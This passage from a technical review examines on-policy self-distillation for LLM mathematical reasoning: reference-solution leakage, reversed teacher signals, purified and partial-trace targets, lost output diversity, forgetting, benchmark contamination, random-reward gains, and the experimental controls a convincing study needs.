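The student started at 0.15 for "wait". With the higher threshold it moves down towards the teacher's 0.12, and with the lower one it moves up towards 0.252. If it reached 0.252, the next target would be 0.342, because the target depends on the student's value and rises as that value rises.

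The formula also supports the suspicion that a tiny cap ruined Qwen3-4B in Ichihara and colleagues' run without a reference. With a threshold of 10⁻⁷ and a student probability of 0.85 for "so", the target for "wait" would be 0.277 if the teacher gave "so" 0.8501, but 0.023 if the teacher gave it 0.8499.

He, Li and colleagues present 10⁻⁷ as OPSD's threshold, but Zhang and colleagues and Ichihara and colleagues both used 0.05 with a thinking teacher, as in Zhao, Xie and colleagues' original experiments. In the example, a threshold of 0.05 would reverse the update only once the student's probability for "so" fell below about 0.83. The reversal is therefore a good explanation of the gains with thinking off, but a less certain explanation of the original gains.

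He, Li and colleagues then reversed the signal on purpose. Their target was proportional to

p(v) × ( p(v) / q(v) )ⁿ

so words that the teacher disfavoured became more likely. In the example with *n* = 1, the target for "wait" is 0.186. At that strength, responses grew to the limit of about 32,000 tokens within 50 to 60 steps, and accuracy dropped to zero because no response reached an answer. A weaker reversal, with *n* = 0.1, worked better. The table shows each method's best checkpoint on AIME 2024 and adds the scores that Ichihara and colleagues (for the smallest model) and Shen, Tong and colleagues measured before training with thinking on.

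| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, thinking off | 14.4 | 23.1 | 27.1 |
| Clipped OPSD, thinking off | 18.3 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Reversed signal, thinking off | 41.0 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| Before training, thinking on | 49.9 | 74.9 | 75.8 |

With thinking off, the reversed signal produced by far the largest gains of any self-distillation method tested on these models. But none of the three models did as well as its untrained version with thinking on. The most likely explanation is that reversing the signal restored the long reasoning that this mode normally omits. The comparison is approximate because the three groups sampled responses slightly differently.

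He, Li and colleagues trained with only one random seed and chose their checkpoints by AIME 2024 score, which inflates the figures in the table, but they also tested the chosen models on six other sets. The smallest model's average over all seven sets rose from 35.6% to 53.3%, compared with 36.7% for clipped OPSD. The models also improved by about 11 to 15 points on science questions and 2 to 6 on logic questions, although they were trained only on math problems.

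### Whether the answer is what leaks

Reversal worked just as well with solutions to other problems. At strength *n* = 1, the models peaked at 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% with these solutions, compared with 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9% with the matching ones. An unrelated solution changes the teacher's probabilities less, so it may have acted as a weaker reversal.

The right solution and an unrelated one also shifted the probabilities of individual words in similar ways. He, Li and colleagues scored 4,000 responses with each. Where both solutions changed a token's log-probability by more than 0.05, they changed it in the same direction at least 91% of the time. For "wait", the average size of the shift was 0.415 with the right solution and 0.226 with an unrelated one, so about half of the effect on this word appeared without any information about the problem. Having any finished solution in its context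 seems to make the teacher assign higher probability to text that resembles a finished solution. The rest of the effect may be leakage, or it may arise because the right solution resembles the student's response more closely.

In a separate measurement, a solution lowered the log-probability of "wait" by 1.04 on average, while a bare answer that matched the student's lowered it by only 0.34. A matching answer also made the teacher slightly more likely to end the response, and a conflicting one made it less likely. Reversing the signal with matching answers stretched Qwen3-1.7B's responses to the length limit but raised its best score by less than two points, so longer responses don't guarantee better reasoning. Reversing it with conflicting answers shrank responses to about three tokens.

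He, Li and colleagues also ran a reference-free control in which a separate, stronger teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The student averaged 53.6% on the seven sets when the teacher had no solution and 51.2% when the teacher could read one, doing worse on six of the seven. The comparison is useful because the stronger teacher had something to teach even without the solution. Access to the solution did slight harm even though neither run involved clipping or reversal.

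Shen, Cheng and colleagues found in May that reversal also helps when models learn from correct answers at the same time. They added the teacher's signal to GRPO, either as is or reversed, and capped the reward for tokens the teacher disfavoured so that a few extreme ones could not dominate. The table gives each run's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems at its best checkpoint.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | With the normal signal | With the reversed signal |
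|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5 | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |

The results include a 30-billion-parameter model and a second model family, so they are less likely to be a quirk of small Qwen models. The smallest gain over GRPO was in the model that already reasoned at length. But Qwen3-8B reached 78.4% on AIME 2024 and 73.4% on AIME 2025, above the 75.8% and 65.6% that Shen, Tong and colleagues measured for the untrained model with thinking on. Training that also rewards correct answers can therefore raise a model's accuracy above what it reaches untrained in thinking mode.

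Shen, Cheng and colleagues argue that the solution was essential, because training collapsed within about 70 steps when they based the extra signal on the student's probabilities alone. But that test removed the whole comparison between teacher and student, so it does not show that the teacher needed the right solution, and the experiments with unrelated solutions suggest that it did not.

### Purified OPSD

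Reversal abandons the idea of learning from the solution. Four other methods try to keep its useful part.

Shen, Tong and colleagues add a copy that reads the solution but not the problem. They assume that whatever this copy predicts comes from the text of the solution and will be useless later, so they divide it out:

target(v) ∝ p₀(v) × T(v) / R(v)

Here p₀ is the untrained model's probability for an answer without the solution, T is the teacher's probability, and R is the probability from the copy without the problem. In the party problem, suppose that the untrained model gives 16 a probability of 0.2 and 12 a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives 16 a probability of 0.9, and the copy without the problem gives it 0.8. Then p₀ × T / R is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.225 for 16 and 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4 for 12. After scaling, the target for 16 is 0.36, compared with 0.9 in ordinary OPSD.

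This target is cautious, but it can discard useful guidance. A copy that has never seen the problem can still get the number to use from a solution that contains "0.75 × 16". If that copy were as confident as the teacher, the target would stay at 0.2 and the student would learn nothing about its mistake. What remains after the division depends on the problem, but it is not necessarily the part that transfers.

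The method worked better than ordinary OPSD on four models that reason at length. The results are averages over the three competition sets after training on one of two collections, using the best checkpoint for each set.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Ordinary OPSD | Purified OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 7B | 38.7 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
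| OLMo-7B-Thinking | 61.3 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

The number of words of doubt also stayed close to its original level in the two models where the researchers counted them.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a separate test that does not select the best checkpoint. After 100 steps, Purified OPSD left the Qwen3 models 0.74 to 1.86 points above their starting accuracy, while ordinary OPSD left them 1.92 to 3.57 points below it. With OLMo, the researchers changed only the target, not the loss. The model scored 55.8% before training, 58.5% after training with the purified target, and 52.4% after training with the ordinary one. The purified target did better with all three seeds.

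In the Qwen tests, both teacher and student had thinking on, so a teacher without a solution would have provided no training signal. The gain must therefore depend on the added text. This is some of the best evidence that a solution can help, although the gain is small and a solution to a different problem might also produce some of it.

### Partial traces

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, limits how much of the solution the teacher can use. The method, AR-OPD, has one teacher read the first half of the solution and another read all of it:

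log target = log half + λ × (log full − log half) − constant

With λ = 0, the student follows the teacher given only the first half of the reference solution, and with λ = 1, it follows the teacher given the whole solution. Values in between keep part of what the second half adds, including the final answer.

Some evidence supports treating the two halves of the solution differently. The signal from the first half predicted whether a response would be correct almost as well as the signal from the whole solution (0.766 versus 0.779, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The signal added by the second half scored only 0.585 by itself.

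Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 58.2% on seven sets of mathematics, programming, science and medical questions before training. Training raised the average to 65.2% with half of the solution, 67.9% with all of it and 70.3% with AR-OPD. Withholding the second half was therefore worse than showing it. AR-OPD also reduced the number of responses that used an unexplained shortcut or referred to the hidden solution, from 23 to 18 at the end of training and from about 13 to 7.5 on average over all checkpoints.

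AR-OPD's advantage in mathematics is weaker than it appears in the main results, where it scores 74.6% on MATH500 and 57.5% on AMC 2023, compared with 71.0% and 55.0% for the full solution. In the tests of different values of λ, the 74.6% came from λ = 0.8 and the 57.5% from λ = 0.6. With λ = 0.6 for both, the MATH500 score was 71.6%, which cuts the lead there from 3.6 points to 0.6. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so the 2.5-point lead on it amounts to one problem.

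Saadi and Wang address a similar issue by averaging over incomplete solutions. When they replaced one correct solution to a problem with another, the averaged teacher's predictions changed less than the ordinary teacher's on 80.4% of 500 problems.

### Training only after the first error

A failed response may contain many good steps before it goes wrong. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured where SDPO's training signal falls in failed responses to science questions. On all three question sets, the average divergence per token was greater in the valid part of the response than in the first wrong sentence, so much of the training acted on steps that were already correct. A strong signal is therefore not necessarily useful, and Tian and colleagues likewise found that the initial divergence between teacher and student did not predict which hint would work best.

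The ROSD method has the model compare a failed response with its shortest correct response to the same question. The model writes a short idea for fixing the failure and quotes the first sentence that contains an error. The teacher receives only the idea, and the loss covers only the quoted sentence and what follows. If the program cannot find the quotation in the response, it trains on the whole response.

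Zhao, Ma and colleagues report that ROSD outperformed both SDPO and GRPO on science questions and tool use, with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a small Llama model, and avoided the late collapse they saw with SDPO. The method's weak point is the diagnosis. If the model quotes a sentence that comes after the real mistake, the loss skips that mistake, and small models are often bad at finding their own errors. The short idea can also contain the answer.

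### A critique that follows the student's steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, keep the loss on every token but give the teacher the student's own attempt with only the faulty steps rewritten. The student is Qwen3-1.7B. The critic, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, uses the reference solution to correct the student's attempts.

| Result on 30 new problems (%) | GRPO | Reference solution | Corrected attempt |
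|---|---|---|---|
| avg@12 | 19.72 | 30.56 | 35.83 |
| Majority vote of 12 | 26.67 | 43.33 | 56.67 |
| pass@12 | 76.67 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

The gain of 5.27 points in avg@12 is 19 more correct responses out of 360. The size of the gain is uncertain because Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint separately for every figure and trained on only 282 problems. The critic was also far larger than the student, so the experiment lacks one of self-distillation's main attractions, independence from a stronger model.

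In their examples, the teacher gave low scores mainly to tokens in the student's mistakes when its prompt contained a corrected attempt, but only if that attempt repeated the student's correct steps. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher gave the correct text low scores too, as it did with a reference solution. The teacher apparently gives higher scores to words that it can copy from its prompt. The method works because the critic has already selected which of the student's words to put there, not because the teacher has learned to recognise a sound step.

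## Tests of transfer, diversity and memorisation

A teacher's token-level scores can look sensible even when training on them makes the student worse at solving problems alone. More informative tests evaluate the trained student on new problems, without a reference and with as many tokens as it normally needs, and measure more than its average score.

### Models that already reason at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues trained five models that reason at length before they answer. Each model trained on 15,000 maths problems, with the full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they let the student think at length during training. They tested each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 16 responses of up to 38,912 tokens to each problem.

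| Average over the three sets (%) | avg@16 before | avg@16 after, mean of three runs | pass@16 before | pass@16 after, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 31.3 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.6 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 59.8 | 84.4 | 82.2 |

All 15 trained models did worse than before training. The largest loss was in the first run on Qwen3-1.7B, which fell to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. The evidence of a loss is strong for the four Qwen models but not for OLMo, where the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 0.2. The drops in pass@16 equal one to four of the 90 problems.

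The damage depended on whether the student had thinking on or off, as Zhang and colleagues also found. When Qwen3-4B trained on responses written with thinking off, its accuracy barely changed (59.1% before, 59.0% after). *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports that adding the solution shifted the teacher's divergence from the student almost twice as much on responses written with thinking on as on those written with it off. Yet the largest lasting gains came from the responses written with thinking off.

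Kaur and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B teach Qwen3-1.7B, with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt. The student scored 39.2% without the solution and 35.0% with it, a difference of 4.2 points (95% interval 1.9 to 6.5). Both runs capped training responses at 4,096 tokens, so the cap alone cannot explain the difference. In this case, the solution made the student less reliable but did not narrow the range of problems it could solve. Both students solved 61 or 62 of the 90 problems at least once, and the one whose teacher had the solution gave slightly more varied answers.

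The losses appeared only when the token limit was high. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models generally did as well as the untrained ones or better, but at 32,000 or more they did only as well or worse. Their average response had shrunk from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400, which helps when the limit is low. Testing only up to 8,000 tokens could therefore have made the training look successful.

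Length limits can also reverse a comparison between references. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, the student trained without a reference scored 10.8 points higher than the one trained with the full trace. When they graded only the first 4,096 tokens of each response, the student trained with the full trace scored higher.

The results also depended on how much of the solution the teacher was given. A teacher given only the final answer produced smaller gains at short length limits than one given the full solution, but its students stayed closer to their original accuracy at long limits. With the full solution in its prompt, the untrained model wrote short responses and still solved most problems. The student learned to write short responses without having the solution that had let the untrained model keep them short.

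Brevity may cause much of the harm by itself. In another run on Qwen3-8B, the teacher was given an instruction to be concise but no solution. The resulting student also wrote less and scored below the untrained model at long length limits. Kaur and colleagues suspect that a teacher given the solution suppresses the points where reasoning could branch, including words such as "wait", but they say that their measurements do not establish the cause.

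Instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long exploratory phase, fared better. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 44.0% to 48.0% on the competition sets, while the thinking version of Qwen3-4B fell from 61.1% to 56.0%. The second phase of He and colleagues' revision training also raised the instruct model's score, by 2.6 points, and lowered the thinking model's, by 3.3.

Training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, gave more mixed results. On new puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 84.1% to 86.5% and OLMo-7B-Instruct from 77.5% to 81.4%. Neither improved on the competition problems, so what they learned transferred only to new puzzles of the same kind. OLMo-7B-Think, a thinking model, had the largest overall gain, 1.6 points.

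### More correct answers, fewer kinds of solution

A model can become more accurate by relying more on the methods it already uses most. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, looked for this effect in SDPO-style training, where the teacher receives one of the student's own correct responses. They trained on multiple-choice science questions and tested on different questions from the same four subjects. Their self-distillation figures come from a version that averages over three demonstrations.

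| Average over four subjects (%) | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 68.7 | 75.3 |

The two Qwen rows compare two training methods, self-distillation and GRPO. Self-distillation scored higher on single answers (73.4 against 71.9), while GRPO solved more questions in 16 tries (83.6 against 78.5). Robert and Qader describe these differences as changes caused by self-distillation, but the table doesn't include the untrained model's scores, so it can't show that either method reduced what the model could do.

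The paper's theory explains why self-distillation might favour familiar solutions. Suppose that a model can solve a problem by method A or method B, and that it uses A *k* times as often. Reinforcement learning gives both the same reward, so in the ideal case the ratio stays at *k*. Under self-distillation it becomes

k × exp( (g_A − g_B) / (1 + β) )

where *g* is the average change in a solution's log-probability when the teacher reads a demonstration, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. Let *k* be 3, so that three demonstrations in four use A. Suppose also that a demonstration doubles the probability of its own method and halves that of the other. Then g_A is 0.75 ln 2 − 0.25 ln 2 = 0.5 ln 2, and g_B is −0.5 ln 2. With no penalty, the ratio rises from 3 to 6, although both methods are correct.

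The derivation assumes a frozen teacher, but in the experiments the teacher slowly followed the student, which could strengthen the effect. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also narrows a model's range in practice, so the methods differ in degree.

The science results fit this account, but they are not the best evidence for it, because 16 random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time. Some of GRPO's lead in pass@16 may therefore come from more varied answers rather than better reasoning.

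A path-finding task avoids this problem. Each graph has several chains of named things, such as birds or fruits, some of which lead to the target. In training, some routes were shorter than others. The self-distilled Qwen3-1.7B did well on similar graphs and had the best pass@1 on larger ones, but its score barely rose with more tries. Its 64 responses to each graph also used the fewest kinds of chain. It failed completely on graphs where the researchers had cut links to one of the two targets. Giving the teacher varied demonstrations from another model did not fix this.

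None of this suggests that the models had memorised answers. The test questions and graphs were not in the training set, so remembering training answers would not have helped. Remembering answers to the test questions would also tend to raise both pass@1 and pass@16. The models seem instead to have become more likely to use a familiar route and less likely to use an alternative.

### Other subjects and forgetting

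Training on one subject can also change what a model does in others. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on a single subject with either GRPO or SDPO and tested it widely. The SDPO results in the table used a frozen teacher.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | GRPO on maths | SDPO on maths | GRPO on science | SDPO on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.7 | 44.7 | 56.4 | 35.0 | 55.6 |
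| GPQA | 62.9 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.6 | 80.8 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.0 |

After training on mathematics, SDPO did much better than GRPO on AIME but lost seven points on logic and four on GPQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that SDPO specialises well but generalises poorly. They suggest that performance drops most on tasks similar enough to the training subject for the updates to affect them, but not similar enough to benefit.

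The results in the paper's own table are more favourable to SDPO than that conclusion. Training on science questions raised the AIME score by 23 points with SDPO and by two with GRPO. The training probably brought out mathematical ability that the model already had, as several OPSD experiments seem to have done, because scientific content is unlikely to produce a gain that large.

The evidence against SDPO is stronger when a model is trained on several subjects in sequence. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO led after the first two stages, but by the end its AIME score had fallen from 56.4% to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category. In another version of SDPO, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step,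 and performance dropped to nearly zero after the third stage.

Changing the teacher during training causes some of the damage. In the mathematics run, updating the teacher only at intervals raised the average score over five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%.

Hübotter and colleagues, by contrast, found that models trained with SDPO lost less of their other skills than models trained with GRPO. Robert and Qader also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which self-distillation caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Robert and Qader propose that fine-tuning causes the most forgetting, dense self-distillation less, and reinforcement learning the least, but they acknowledge that Hübotter and colleagues' result contradicts the order of the last two.

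They point out that one study trained on a single task and the other on a sequence. This can't be the whole explanation, because SDPO had already lost more than GRPO after training on mathematics alone. The training subject may matter more. Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after training on programming. When Wang and colleagues trained on programming, the average over GPQA, logic and general knowledge was 76.5% with SDPO and 76.7% with GRPO, close to the 76.9% before training. After mathematics, the averages were 72.9% with SDPO and 76.5% with GRPO.

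### Remembered benchmark problems

The web text a model trained on before its self-correction training may also have included the test problems, since benchmarks and their solutions circulate online. Researchers call this contamination, and they can look for it in three ways.

The simplest test for memorisation is to give a model only the start of a problem and check whether it can fill in the missing details. If a model is given only the fact that Christina has invited 16 friends to a party, and it then supplies the figures of 0.75 gift bags per guest and $2 per bag, the problem was almost certainly in its training data.

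Another test changes the numbers in the problem. With 24 friends, Christina needs 18 bags and spends $36, so a model that still answers $24 is recalling the original answer. A general fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, as they do in GSM-Hard.

Researchers can also use problems published after the model's training data ends, or generate new ones. New contest problems may be harder than old ones, so it helps to run a second model on both the old and new problems.

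In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problems completed exactly (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

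Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B added the missing "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, and Llama answered 2.4%. On the new LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2% and Llama scored 1%.

Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3, the model family that most of the evidence on OPSD comes from. AIME 2024 is therefore a doubtful test for these models. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are safer, but both took place a few months before Qwen3's release, so it may have been trained on their problems.

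Remembered problems raise a model's score both before and after training, so contamination does not automatically create a gain. It confounds studies of learning when training makes remembered answers easier to produce.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

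Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and attribute the gains to memory. One possible mechanism is GRPO's limit on updates, which typically stops a token's probability from rising above 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect. Random updates may therefore favour outputs the model was already likely to produce, including remembered answers.

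Much of the improvement also came from format. The untrained model did far better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Training with the template mostly raised the model to the level it had already reached without one.

To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, 700 for training and 300 for testing at each of two lengths. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded as the expressions grew longer. Rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. The results are convincing for arithmetic, but the test differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides contamination, and its correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers.

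Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They calculate that the bias from the update limit is too small to teach the model anything, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic task. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory account with an analysis of the model's internal circuits.

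*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as training inputs, so there was no problem to remember. The results still differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Apparently the instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Memory is therefore a good explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but not for every gain from random rewards.

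### How these effects imitate self-correction

Suppose a model fails the party problem, is told that $18 is wrong, and then recalls a published solution. It could correctly report that it deducted the absent guests twice and give the right total, yet it might still fail the caterer problem. Being told that an answer is wrong, being asked to reflect or being given a different format could each be enough to prompt this recall.

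Uninformative feedback can also raise scores in a prompting experiment, which makes it look as if the model learned from the feedback. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rethinks its answers after receiving verdicts on them. It did worse with random verdicts than with verdicts based on a majority vote, but still better than the plain model. The suggested reason is that the model usually keeps an answer it can derive reliably, while on hard questions even a random "wrong" makes it reconsider.

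A gain during training may not come from what the training was meant to teach. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, but random rewards produced 21.4, so not all of the first gain can be credited to learning from correct answers. OPSD results need the same caution, because students often gained as much with no reference solution, or with the solution to another problem, as with the right one.

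### What a convincing study needs

Robert and Qader ask for four controls: a missing or random reference, equal computing budgets, a comparison of older and newer benchmarks, and a model outside the Qwen family. The other results on correction suggest several more controls.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Test on new problems, with no reference or verdict | Mistaking a copied or leaked answer for a lesson |
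| Review correct first answers as well as wrong ones | Overlooking correct answers that the model spoils |
| Allow the same number of tries and tokens without reflection | Crediting reflection with the effect of extra attempts |
| Repeat the training without a reference | Crediting the solution with what training does anyway |
| Repeat it with another problem's solution | Crediting the content with the effect of any well-written example |
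| Use newly published or generated problems | Mistaking a remembered benchmark for reasoning |
| Report pass@k with avg@k, on questions that are hard to guess | Mistaking more reliable use of old methods for new ability |
| Test at full response length, with thinking on and off | Mistaking a change in length or mode for better reasoning |
| Test other subjects and earlier skills | Overlooking what the model has forgotten |
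| Include a second model family | Mistaking a quirk of Qwen for a general result |
| Train several times and fix the checkpoint in advance | Mistaking luck or selection for an effect |

Few studies use even half of these controls, and apparently none uses them all. Kaur and colleagues trained every model three times, included OLMo, reported pass@16 and varied the response length, but did not repeat their main self-distillation runs without a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues come closest to using all the controls, but their test problems came from a public collection and from contests held before either model they trained was released, so the models' training data may already have included some of the answers.
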